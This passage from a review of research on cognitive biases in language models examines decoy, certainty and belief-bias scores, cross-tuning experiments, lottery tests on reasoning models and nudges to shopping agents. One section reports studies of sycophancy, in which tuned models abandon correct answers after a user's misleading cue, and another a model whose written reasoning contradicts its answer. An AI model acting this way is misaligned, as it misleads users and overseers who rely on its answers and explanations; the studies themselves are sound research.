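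The other remedy is to compare two sets of three options with opposite decoys. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, found that many researchers had analysed such data in a way that can create an effect or hide one. In their example, someone picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in one set, and the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in the other. Pooling the choices gives the target 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. But the target's share is 60% in one set and 40% in the other, which averages to 50%, or no effect. The two methods agree when both sets have the same total number of target and competitor choices. This is usually nearly true for people, who rarely pick decoys. It may not be true for a model that often picks them, so averaging the two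 shares is safer.

Itzhak and colleagues' published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. Suppose the decoy changes from one that favours the cheap option to one that favours the expensive option. If both scores use the same control prompts, the expensive option's share rises by

expensive-target score + cheap-target score + share choosing the decoy that favours the cheap option.

For a model that guesses, this sum is correctly zero (−1/6 − 1/6 + 1/3). For DaVinci, which takes the last product almost every time and so picks the decoy in about a third of the prompts, it is about 0.01. The study doesn't report how often most models picked the decoy, but that share can't be negative, so the two scores alone give a minimum for the sum. That minimum is 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.21 for Mistral-Instruct, so their choices depended on which decoy was present and not on position alone. The minimum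 is only 0.06 for DaVinci-003 and 0.02 for Flan-T5.

Katsimpokis and colleagues also show how opposite decoys, one for each option, can test regularity indirectly. Without a decoy, the two options' shares add up to 100%. If adding a decoy never raises an option's share, the two target shares can't add up to more than 100% either, so an average above 50% violates regularity. But Rath and colleagues point out that this test can miss a violation when one decoy raises its target's share and the other lowers its own target's, because the two effects cancel out. This happens with Flan-T5, whose scores of −0.18 and 0.20 put the average at 51%, close to the 50% expected with no effect, even though adding a decoy changed its choices in both sets.

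### Flan-T5's preference for the expensive option

Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the control prompts. When that product was the target, a decoy could not raise its share further, so the score could not be above zero. The score was −0.18 because Flan-T5 sometimes switched from the target to the decoy, which was worse. Regularity allows a new option to take customers from an old one, so these switches do not violate it. But Flan-T5 chose the decoy far more often than the students in 1982, who picked it about 2% of the time.

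The same preference makes the score of 0.20 for cheap targets harder to interpret. If Flan-T5 almost never chose the cheap product without a decoy, any change in its answers could only raise that product's share. Suppose it always picked the expensive product when offered two products, but guessed at random in 27% of the prompts that offered three. The expensive product's share would fall by 18 percentage points and the cheap one's would rise by 9. Guessing could therefore produce all of the −0.18 and nearly half of the 0.20. Starting from an even split, as Huber, Payne and Puto advised, would have left room for the shares to move in either direction.

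The starting preference may also explain some of the variation between products. Itzhak and colleagues report that Flan-T5 and DaVinci-003 showed the effect for cheap targets in all four product classes, but to different degrees. For DaVinci-003 and real estate, the score rose as the gap between the two prices widened. The researchers find this intuitive and note that the human experiments did not examine it. A wider gap probably also changes how often the model picks the cheap property without a decoy, so comparing pairs with similar control shares would better show the gap's own effect.

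### The certainty scores

Both lottery sets offer two options, so a model whose answers don't depend on the question scores zero. This makes a positive score easier to interpret than in the decoy test, but DaVinci's 0.00 could mean either that it showed no bias or that its answers didn't depend on the question.

DaVinci-003 had the strongest result in the study, with a score of 0.67. To get that score, it must have chosen the sure option in at least 67% of the treatment prompts and the corresponding option in at most 33% of the control prompts. Lower scores, such as 0.24 for DaVinci-002 and 0.29 for Mistral-Instruct, are possible even if the majority choice is the same in both conditions. With one example in the prompt, DaVinci-003's score fell to 0.43, close to the 0.45 from Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. The similarity may be a coincidence, since 0.43 averages over many prompts and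 0.45 over people answering a single pair of questions.

A single trained model may also give an unrepresentative score. In their 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues trained T5 three times on part of Flan-T5's instruction data, changing only the random seed. The three certainty scores were 0.25, −0.01 and 0.11. The original Flan-T5's score of 0.17 and the pretrained T5's 0.09 are both within this range. Because scores vary so much between training runs, the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 on this test is weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

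### What the belief scores measure

For syllogisms, Itzhak and colleagues treat the correct answer as the target and calculate two scores. The valid score is the share of correct answers on valid arguments with believable conclusions, minus the share on valid arguments with invented words. The invalid score is the share of correct answers on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, minus the share on invalid arguments with invented words.

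In all the real-word arguments that these definitions include, logic and belief lead to the same answer, so a positive score means that belief helped the model answer correctly. But in the study's own example of the bias, a model wrongly accepts the invalid diamond argument because its conclusion is believable. The definitions leave out arguments of that type, as well as valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. These two types make up half of the treatment set.

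Other parts of the study treat the scores as measures of lost accuracy. The discussion says that accuracy is between 19% and 61% lower on the treatment prompts, "as expressed by the bias scores". The 19% matches DaVinci-002's valid score, but no score in the main results matches the 61%. By the study's stated definition, a score of 0.19 means that accuracy is higher, not lower, on the included treatment prompts.

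The comparison of two sizes of Flan-T5 points the same way. The larger model, with 11 billion weights, had a lower invalid score than the one with 3 billion. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to the larger model wrongly accepting more of the invalid arguments with invented words. By the stated definition, more mistakes on those arguments would raise the score, because it subtracts accuracy on them. They would lower it if the score were instead

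share of invalid, believable arguments accepted − share of invalid, invented-word arguments accepted,

which does measure harm. The caption of one chart adds to the confusion by attributing the lower score to better accuracy on invented words. Itzhak and colleagues provide a script in their code repository that calculates the scores, and anyone who reuses them should check which comparison it makes.

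Even if they used the stated definition, the scores depend heavily on how a model treats invented words. The table shows what five imaginary models would score.

| How the model answers | Valid score | Invalid score |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Calls every argument valid | 0 | 0 |
| Follows belief with real words and guesses with invented ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows belief with real words and calls every invented-word argument valid | 0 | 1 |
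| Ignores belief and logic, accepting 50% of arguments with real words and 90% with invented ones | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The pretrained models' scores near zero could thus come from perfect logic or from no logic at all. Lampinen and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 model tended to call arguments with invented words valid, which lowers the valid score and raises the invalid one. DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 fit this pattern, with valid scores of about 0.2 and invalid scores of 0.55 and 0.65.

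OLMo, one of the models in the 2025 study, scored −0.32 on valid arguments and 0.53 on invalid ones after instruction tuning. Tuning may have made the model call arguments with real words invalid more often than those with invented words, which would lower the valid score and raise the invalid one, as in the last row of the table. Adding the two scores cancels such a shift. OLMo's sum is 0.21, far less than Flan-T5's 0.89. The sum also rises if the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments better with real words than with invented ones, so it isn't a pure measure of belief either.

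Measuring the effect of belief by comparing believable with unbelievable conclusions, as the 1983 experiments did, would avoid most of these problems. The models' existing answers are enough for this comparison, because the treatment set has equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments of each kind. Scores for invented words could then be reported separately, as a check on how well the model reasons when belief neither helps nor interferes.

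### Accuracy and bias together

Accuracy on the syllogisms rose from DaVinci to DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, and so did the belief scores. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy does not necessarily reduce bias. This is true, but some of the joint rise is unsurprising given how the scores are defined. Suppose a model calls every argument valid, then learns to reject only invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Its accuracy on real-word arguments rises from 50% to 75%, and its invalid score rises from 0 to 1. The model has improved on arguments where belief helps and has not become worse on any others.

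GPT-4 did not continue the trend. It judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any earlier GPT model, but had lower belief scores than DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003. In this comparison, it scored 0.07 for valid arguments and 0.49 for invalid ones. A model that answered everything correctly would score zero on both, so accuracy and belief scores cannot keep rising together.

Size had no uniform effect. The larger Flan-T5 scored higher than the smaller one on decoys with a cheap target, on certainty and on belief with valid arguments, but lower on the other two scores. One of these lower scores is related to its tendency to choose expensive products. The other, for belief with invalid arguments, is misleading here because the larger model accepted more of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is the mistake in the diamond example. On this kind of argument, belief bias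 seems to have been stronger in the larger model.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Itzhak and colleagues also tried examples that shared only the format of the test, to show the models how to answer without pushing them towards the target. They put an arbitrary choice, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, before questions about lotteries or products, and a short piece of mathematical reasoning before syllogisms. In one of the mathematical examples, a customer puts $20 into a machine that sells sodas for $10, and the example rejects the conclusion that the customer can buy only one soda. They wrote five examples for each bias and drew from them at random. They calculated the decoy scores for real estate only, to save on computing.

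For DaVinci-003, the study reports no clear trend in the decoy and certainty scores beyond a small drop with the first example. However, the certainty score fell from 0.67 to 0.43, which is not small compared with the differences between models. The belief score fell more noticeably as examples were added, but a significant bias remained. The study also tested solved syllogisms that used a separate set of invented words. These reduced the bias more than the mathematical examples did according to the study's text, but less according to a chart caption.

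Most of the other tuned models gave similar results, but Mistral-Instruct's belief and decoy scores fell steadily with more examples while its certainty score rose.

The pretrained models matter more for the main comparison, because their low scores might only have meant that they could not follow the format. If so, examples should have raised the scores. Most models' scores stayed low, which is evidence against that explanation, although the researchers could not rule out every effect of how they read the answers. But pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 with examples, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's 0.29 without them. So at least one pretrained model could show as strong a certainty effect as its tuned version without any change to its weights.

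## Whether the biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning

In the 2023 study, every tuned model scored higher on the certainty effect and belief bias than the pretrained model it came from. A model might learn these biases during tuning, because instruction data and human ratings reflect people's choices and arguments. Or it might already have learned them from its pretraining text, and tuning might only have made them visible. Itzhak and colleagues left the question open, though they suggested that the tuning data might contain questions and answers like those in their tests. The answer matters for reducing a bias, because replacing instruction data costs developers far less than repeating pretraining.

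Two years later, Itzhak and colleagues reported scores that broke the earlier pattern. They came from OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights.

| Score | Pretrained OLMo | Tuned OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 |

All three tuned scores differ significantly from zero, and the negative certainty score is the reverse of the human effect. A shift towards calling real-word arguments invalid could explain why the belief scores moved in opposite directions. T5, by contrast, had followed the 2023 pattern. The two models differed in both pretraining and instruction data, and chance could also have affected their scores, so Itzhak and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the three factors.

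### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues began with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from possible causes to their effects. The causes are pretraining, instruction data and randomness in training. The effects are an observed bias, which the tests measure, and a latent bias, a hypothetical tendency inside the model that the observed bias reflects. They assumed that pretraining acts mainly on the latent bias, because pretrained models had low scores, and that randomness affects only the observed bias. Their experiments don't measure latent bias directly, so these assumptions remain untested.

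The researchers repeated each tuning run with three random seeds to measure the effect of randomness. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction data, they also tuned each model on the other's data, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, which contains conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Two models, two datasets and three seeds gave 12 tuned models. If the instruction data determines the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar bias scores. If pretraining determines them, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores.

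Tuning all the weights 12 times would have taken a lot of compute, so Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. To check whether this lighter training was adequate, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Pretrained T5 scored 23%, the LoRA versions tuned on Flan scored 51%, and the original Flan-T5 scored 55%.

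### The benchmark behind most of the scores

Thirty of the 32 bias scores for each model came from a benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) published in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. From a list of 188 biases, they selected 30 that publications on management often mention, such as anchoring, loss aversion and stereotyping. For each bias they wrote a control and a treatment question with gaps, which GPT-4o filled with details from management scenarios. They checked 300 of the 30,000 resulting tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

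Most answers are points on a scale, such as a percentage of a budget, so the usual score is

score = ± (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers,

with the sign chosen so that a positive score matches the human bias. If a suggested figure raises a model's allocation from 40% to 50%, the score is 0.20. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.50, although the allocation again grew by ten points.

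Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested. Their list includes none of the three biases tested in 2023. Itzhak and colleagues brought the total to 32 by adding only the certainty score and the belief score for valid arguments, so their general conclusion is based mostly on other biases and does not cover the decoy effect.

### How much the training runs differed

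Bias scores varied slightly more from seed to seed than MMLU scores did, and a few varied widely. On status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. On in-group bias, the three T5 models tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67, while the original Flan-T5 scored 0.90.

Itzhak and colleagues averaged each score over the three seeds and compared the averages with the scores of the original tuned models. The correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. At 0.49, one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, though the researchers describe both correlations as strong. The models compared shared a pretrained model and used instruction data from the same collection, so matching both still leaves much of a model's bias pattern unexplained.

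OLMo's negative certainty score is one of the results that did not recur. It averaged 0.00 over the three new runs, so the original −0.13 may have been due to chance in one training run. The negative belief score was more reliable, falling between −0.14 and −0.26 in all three runs.

### What changed when the data changed

The table gives the scores from all 12 models on the two measures taken from the 2023 tests.

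| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Certainty, three runs | Belief with valid arguments, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |

The belief scores are the study's clearest evidence that the biases come from pretraining. All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, whichever data they were tuned on. T5's certainty scores were also higher than OLMo's, by 0.13 on average, but the two groups overlap, and the difference is about as large as the typical variation among models with the same pretraining.

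To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and tested which way of grouping the models put similar ones together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it takes the average distance to models in the other group, subtracts the average distance to models in its own group, and divides by the larger of the two averages. A model at an average distance of 0.9 from its own group and 1.0 from the other scores 0.1. Values near 1 indicate tight, well-separated groups, and values near 0 indicate groups that overlap.

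| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, about 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model worked better than grouping them by instruction data on both sets of scores, and significantly better than chance. It also did at least as well as K-means, an algorithm that groups models by their scores alone. But the groups are loose. On the 32 scores, two models with the same pretraining were on average 11% closer together than two with different pretraining. For instruction data, the figure was 4%. With the more detailed scenario scores, grouping by instruction data was also significantly better than chance.

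Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. They report no significance for these figures, and their test could not have found any. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so any given division would rank first by chance one time in ten.

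### Whether pretraining dominates

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of the biases. On the project's website, they go further and describe the biases as "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". Cross-tuning supports the first claim better than the second, because it compares tuned models with each other. The 2023 study instead compared models before and after tuning.

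The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose one pretrained model scores 0.05 and another −0.05, and tuning on any instruction data adds 0.40 to both. The tuned models then score 0.45 and 0.35, so they group by pretraining, even though tuning produced most of the bias in each. The belief score for invalid arguments, which is not included in the vectors, shows a similar pattern. It was close to zero in both pretrained models, but 0.53 in the original tuned OLMo and 0.39 in Flan-T5.

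On belief bias with valid arguments, every tuned OLMo scored lower than every tuned T5, but before tuning OLMo scored slightly higher than T5. The pretrained models may have differed in a way the test could not detect. Or the two models may have learned different things from the same instructions, in which case neither had the bias before tuning. Scores for the pretrained models on all 32 measures would help decide between these explanations, but the study gives them for only a few.

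OLMo and T5 also differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo handles a prompt and its answer in a single network, while T5 is larger and uses separate parts for reading and writing. Either difference could affect the scores even if both models had learned from the same text. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in size and design, so the check on those models partly addresses this objection. It also partly addresses the worry that LoRA keeps tuned models too close to their starting points by leaving the original weights in place, because other developers had tuned all the weights of the six models in that check. The twelve tuned versions of OLMo and T5 provide a good deal of evidence about those two models, but the two experiments together involve only four pretrained models, so they provide little evidence about how much pretraining matters in general.

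### Models that cannot yet answer

A pretrained model may also score near zero for bias because it can't do the task. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 1 billion weights seemed to be among the less biased, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. Tuning can also make a bias easier to detect if it makes a model's choices more systematic. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted several utility models to language models' choices between lotteries. The best one correctly predicted 70% of the choices of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 94% of those of its instruction-tuned version.

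Two studies of a different bias, published three months apart in 2026, reached opposite conclusions largely because of this problem. Both tested whether a model gives up a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) gave identical prompts to pretrained and tuned models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Pretrained Llama switched to the wrong answer 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. Three of the other four model families showed a similar gap, and the researchers attributed the bias largely to tuning.

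*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) showed that such comparisons between pretrained and fine-tuned models mislead when the prompts use a chat format. Four of six pretrained models rarely answered correctly in that format even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. With plain-text questions, pretrained models often followed the cues. On questions that both versions could answer, fine-tuning significantly reduced the bias in four of the six model families.

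The October experiments also show how tuning can bring out a bias that its data does not teach. Tuning pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, none containing a misleading cue, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue in the prompt had part of the same effect without any training. The certainty effect may work similarly in at least one model, since worked examples alone raised pretrained Mistral's certainty score to the level of its tuned version. Tuning did more than bring out the bias, however, since the final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons.

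### Following other biases through training

A test that doesn't require an answer can avoid the format problem. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give to stereotyped sentences and to matching sentences that contradict the stereotype. It covered more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed mostly stable, including through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

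They also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text, which is not possible with cross-tuning. On one of the two sets of sentences, models trained on one or the other of two large text collections favoured the stereotype in 61% or 62% of pairs, and a model trained on a mixture favoured it in 63%. The choice of text made little difference to the overall score, though it mattered more for some kinds of stereotype. These results fit the view that such biases form early. But a stereotype is largely an association between words, which models learn directly from next-token prediction, so a preference for guaranteed prizes may develop differently.

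Differences between pretrained models can also survive identical tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that RLHF reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. This was true even when developers had trained both on the same human preferences. The same contrast appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities, the kind of evidence the cross-tuning study lacks.

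Other biases seem to begin after pretraining. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that models acquire a bias in judging geopolitical events in the later stages of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options through two versions of OLMo with 32 billion weights. In the version for general chat, the preference hardly changed during instruction tuning but jumped when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the version for step-by-step reasoning, which went through the same kinds of training, the preference stayed near its starting level. That version's pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning instead of better and worse chat replies, so the content of the training data probably caused the jump.

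## Lottery and decoy tests on newer models

The models in the 2023 study answered directly. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some also work as agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping by clicking through web pages. Both changes could affect the biases. A model that calculates average payouts before choosing may be less likely to favor a sure prize, and an agent encounters a decoy among pictures, badges and star ratings instead of in a three-line question.

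### Lotteries and expected value

According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), Ross and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had weaker prospect-theory biases than the GPT-3 model Binz and Schulz had tested. Later work separates reasoning models from ordinary chat models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same lottery choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They wrote three pairs of lotteries that resemble the classic ones without copying them, which makes recall less likely. They varied the order of the options and described the outcomes as gains or losses. They asked each version of a question ten times, with some randomness in the model's answers, so each result is a frequency instead of a single choice.

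They then compared these frequencies with the choices of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payout. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for chat models such as GPT-4.1. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from that strategy. The reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whatever the order of the options, while the chat models often changed theirs. Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains also affected the chat models more than it affected people.

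*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, that each chose between a gamble and a sure sum. Most usually chose the option with the higher average payout, but when the payouts were equal on average, most took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials. The exceptions included GPT-4o mini, which took the gamble in 54% of trials even when the gamble's average payout was lower, and Llama 4 Maverick, which seldom gambled whichever option paid more on average.

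Most of these models therefore do not simply maximise expected value, because they tend to choose a sure outcome over a risky one when doing so does not lower the expected value. This tendency alone does not show a certainty effect, since ordinary risk aversion would also produce it.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four axioms of expected utility theory, including independence. Models followed the axioms more often when they could reason before answering. The headline score combines all four axioms, so it does not show how often a model switched its choice within a common-ratio pair. In a separate test, the small open model Qwen3-4B moved from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout rose above the sure sum. A model that always chose the option with the higher average payout would have a certainty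 score of zero.

### What a fitted curve can predict

Many researchers fit prospect theory to a model's choices instead of testing for the certainty effect directly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* found that prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of nine models. The theory often fits smaller models badly. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), using prompts that forbade reasoning, found no reliable fit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, though the fit was better for larger models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory captured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

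Even an excellent fit is weak evidence about the certainty effect if it comes from only a few lotteries. In their main analysis, Ge and colleagues estimated almost the same value and weighting curves for GPT-5.1 as for people. The two differed in how consistently they chose, especially when the outcomes were losses. The table uses these estimates and the 1992 formula for decision weights to analyze two choices. The first is between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and the second divides both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%. Someone shows the certainty effect on this pair of choices if the ratio of the two amounts' values lies between the two ratios of decision weights.

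| | w(0.80) / w(1) | v(3,000) / v(4,000) | w(0.20) / w(0.25) | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | Sure 3,000, then chance of 4,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | Sure 3,000, then chance of 4,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.76 | Chance of 4,000 both times |
| Exact expected value | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Chance of 4,000 both times |

GPT-5.1 chose much like an expected-value maximiser on the lotteries in the experiment, yet the curve fitted to its choices predicts that it would switch as people do on Kahneman and Tversky's pair. Three pairs of lotteries are too few to settle which prediction is right. The estimates also depend heavily on the version of the theory used. With a more standard version, the exponent for people's values fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Ge and colleagues advise caution with such figures.

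To test for the common-ratio effect, researchers can give the model both lottery questions many times each and check whether its majority choice switches. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend this stricter standard because random choice can produce the common-ratio pattern even under expected utility theory.

### Written reasoning and wording

Mathematical training seems to matter more than a request to explain. Ge and colleagues compared open models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that the mathematical versions were consistently closer to expected value. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical justification often moved them back. They suggest that a chat model without mathematical training may only become wordier when asked for mathematics.

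The reasoning a model writes does not always match its choice. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B chooses between receiving $20 and $30. It reasons that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money, concludes it should answer "Indifferent", and then answers that it prefers the $30.

Results also depend on how the lottery is presented. In one condition, Ge and colleagues replaced statements such as "70% chance of $100" with a list of 20 or 100 past payouts. This moved people's choices towards expected value but moved those of all the leading models away from it. The shift was slight for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the chat models.

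The story around the numbers can also affect a model's choices. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether models take more risks when facing losses, and found that the scenario and the wording of the options also influenced their choices. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the safe option paid out in a currency that people either did or did not prefer. Whether people preferred the currency changed the choices of ChatGPT and Qwen about as much as the size of the payment did. New lottery tests should therefore vary the setting and the unit of payment as well as the amounts.

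### Tests with a dominated option

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tests for the decoy effect when language models choose among job applicants. In one prompt, the model plays a recruiter hiring a nurse and is told that two skills are equally important.

| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
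| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between applicants for six jobs, presenting the applicants in all six possible orders. For GPT-4 they collected 100 answers for each order, or 600 for each set of applicants. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities of the answers directly. Adding the decoy raised the target's share for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. For the sixth job, mechanical engineer, the effect appeared with GPT-4 when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

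This is stronger evidence than most of the 2023 decoy scores. The control offered two applicants and the treatment three, so guessing would have lowered the target's share, but the share rose. As the theory predicts, adding an applicant worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, and adding one worse than both had little influence. A warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the effect. But both models date from 2023 or earlier, and order and labels strongly influenced their answers, so the result depends heavily on how these were balanced.

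*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found the decoy effect in several GPT models. It also found repulsion, the similarity effect and the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when it becomes the middle one. The models' answers depended on the set of options even when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a decision.

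He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, told GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models to adopt personality traits such as agreeableness, then tested them for eight biases. They list the decoy effect as one of six common biases. That result is hard to interpret because their phone template labels the third phone "Phone C (Decoy)". A model trained on text about decoys could respond to the label alone.

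Many versions of Phone C, the intended decoy, may not be decoys. Phone C has the same camera and memory as Phone A, the target, so it is a decoy only if its battery is no better and its price no lower. The template allows target prices of $800 and $900 but decoy prices of $600, $850 and $1,000, and it allows a 3,500 mAh battery in the decoy beside a 3,000 mAh battery in the target. If He and Liu combined the listed values freely, the target dominates Phone C in only 9 of the 24 combinations of price and battery. In the other 15, choosing Phone C could be sensible.

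### Similar labels in Jev

The largest of these experiments tested the broader principle that adding an option should leave the odds between two others unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, spent less than $7 on 299,463 calls to Jev, an online model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They registered their predictions, test items and analysis code beforehand, so they could not pick the most favourable analysis after seeing the results.

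Jev had to label short texts, such as a customer's message to a bank. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the most probable wrong label, then added a third. They presented the three labels in all six orders and ran each set of options twice, which let them separate the effect of the added label from the variation between identical calls.

Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which raised the odds of the correct answer by about 10%. Rajput and colleagues had registered in advance that an attraction effect would raise the odds of the wrong answer, so they rejected the hypothesis of an attraction effect.

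That rejection is not relevant to Huber and colleagues' decoys, because neither of two similar labels for a bank message is a worse version of the other. Jev's answers support the older similarity hypothesis, that a new option takes most from the options it resembles. The odds can also change without violating regularity. When the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the odds moved towards the correct label, but the correct label's average probability fell slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640.

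The experiment gives another reason to keep the number of options in a decoy test fixed. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the odds between the original two typically changed by a factor of 2.8. Rajput and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained model, by reading the probability of each option's name. Adding one label typically changed that model's odds by a factor of two to three. Itzhak and colleagues had tested their pretrained models in a similar way, so some of the change between their two-product and three-product prompts could have come from the extra option alone.

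Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the dependence on the other options. It also made Jev pick the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options had evidently helped Jev, so removing this dependence may reduce accuracy.

The order of the options also affects models' choices, especially when the options are similarly attractive. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between two investments, then chose again with the order reversed. When the two were equally attractive, the models picked the same position both times in 42% of comparisons. They did so in 14% of comparisons when one investment offered a higher return for more risk, and in none of 1,260 comparisons when one was better outright. Position therefore affects a model's answer most at the even split that Huber, Payne and Puto recommended.

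### Agents on web pages

An agent shopping online has to find the options, read the page and click, so a bias in a model's written answers may not carry over to its purchases. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) report in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that their co-author Kevin Bösch showed in 2025 that decoys influence such agents' product choices. Their own experiment tested two other influences in a simulated grocery shop: a preselected product and a label saying that a product had the highest customer satisfaction.

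The 3,600 agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company, with reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. The researchers randomised the positions and favoured each product equally often, so agents that weren't influenced should pick the favoured product half the time.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
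|---|---|---|
| No influence | 50% | 49% |
| Product preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

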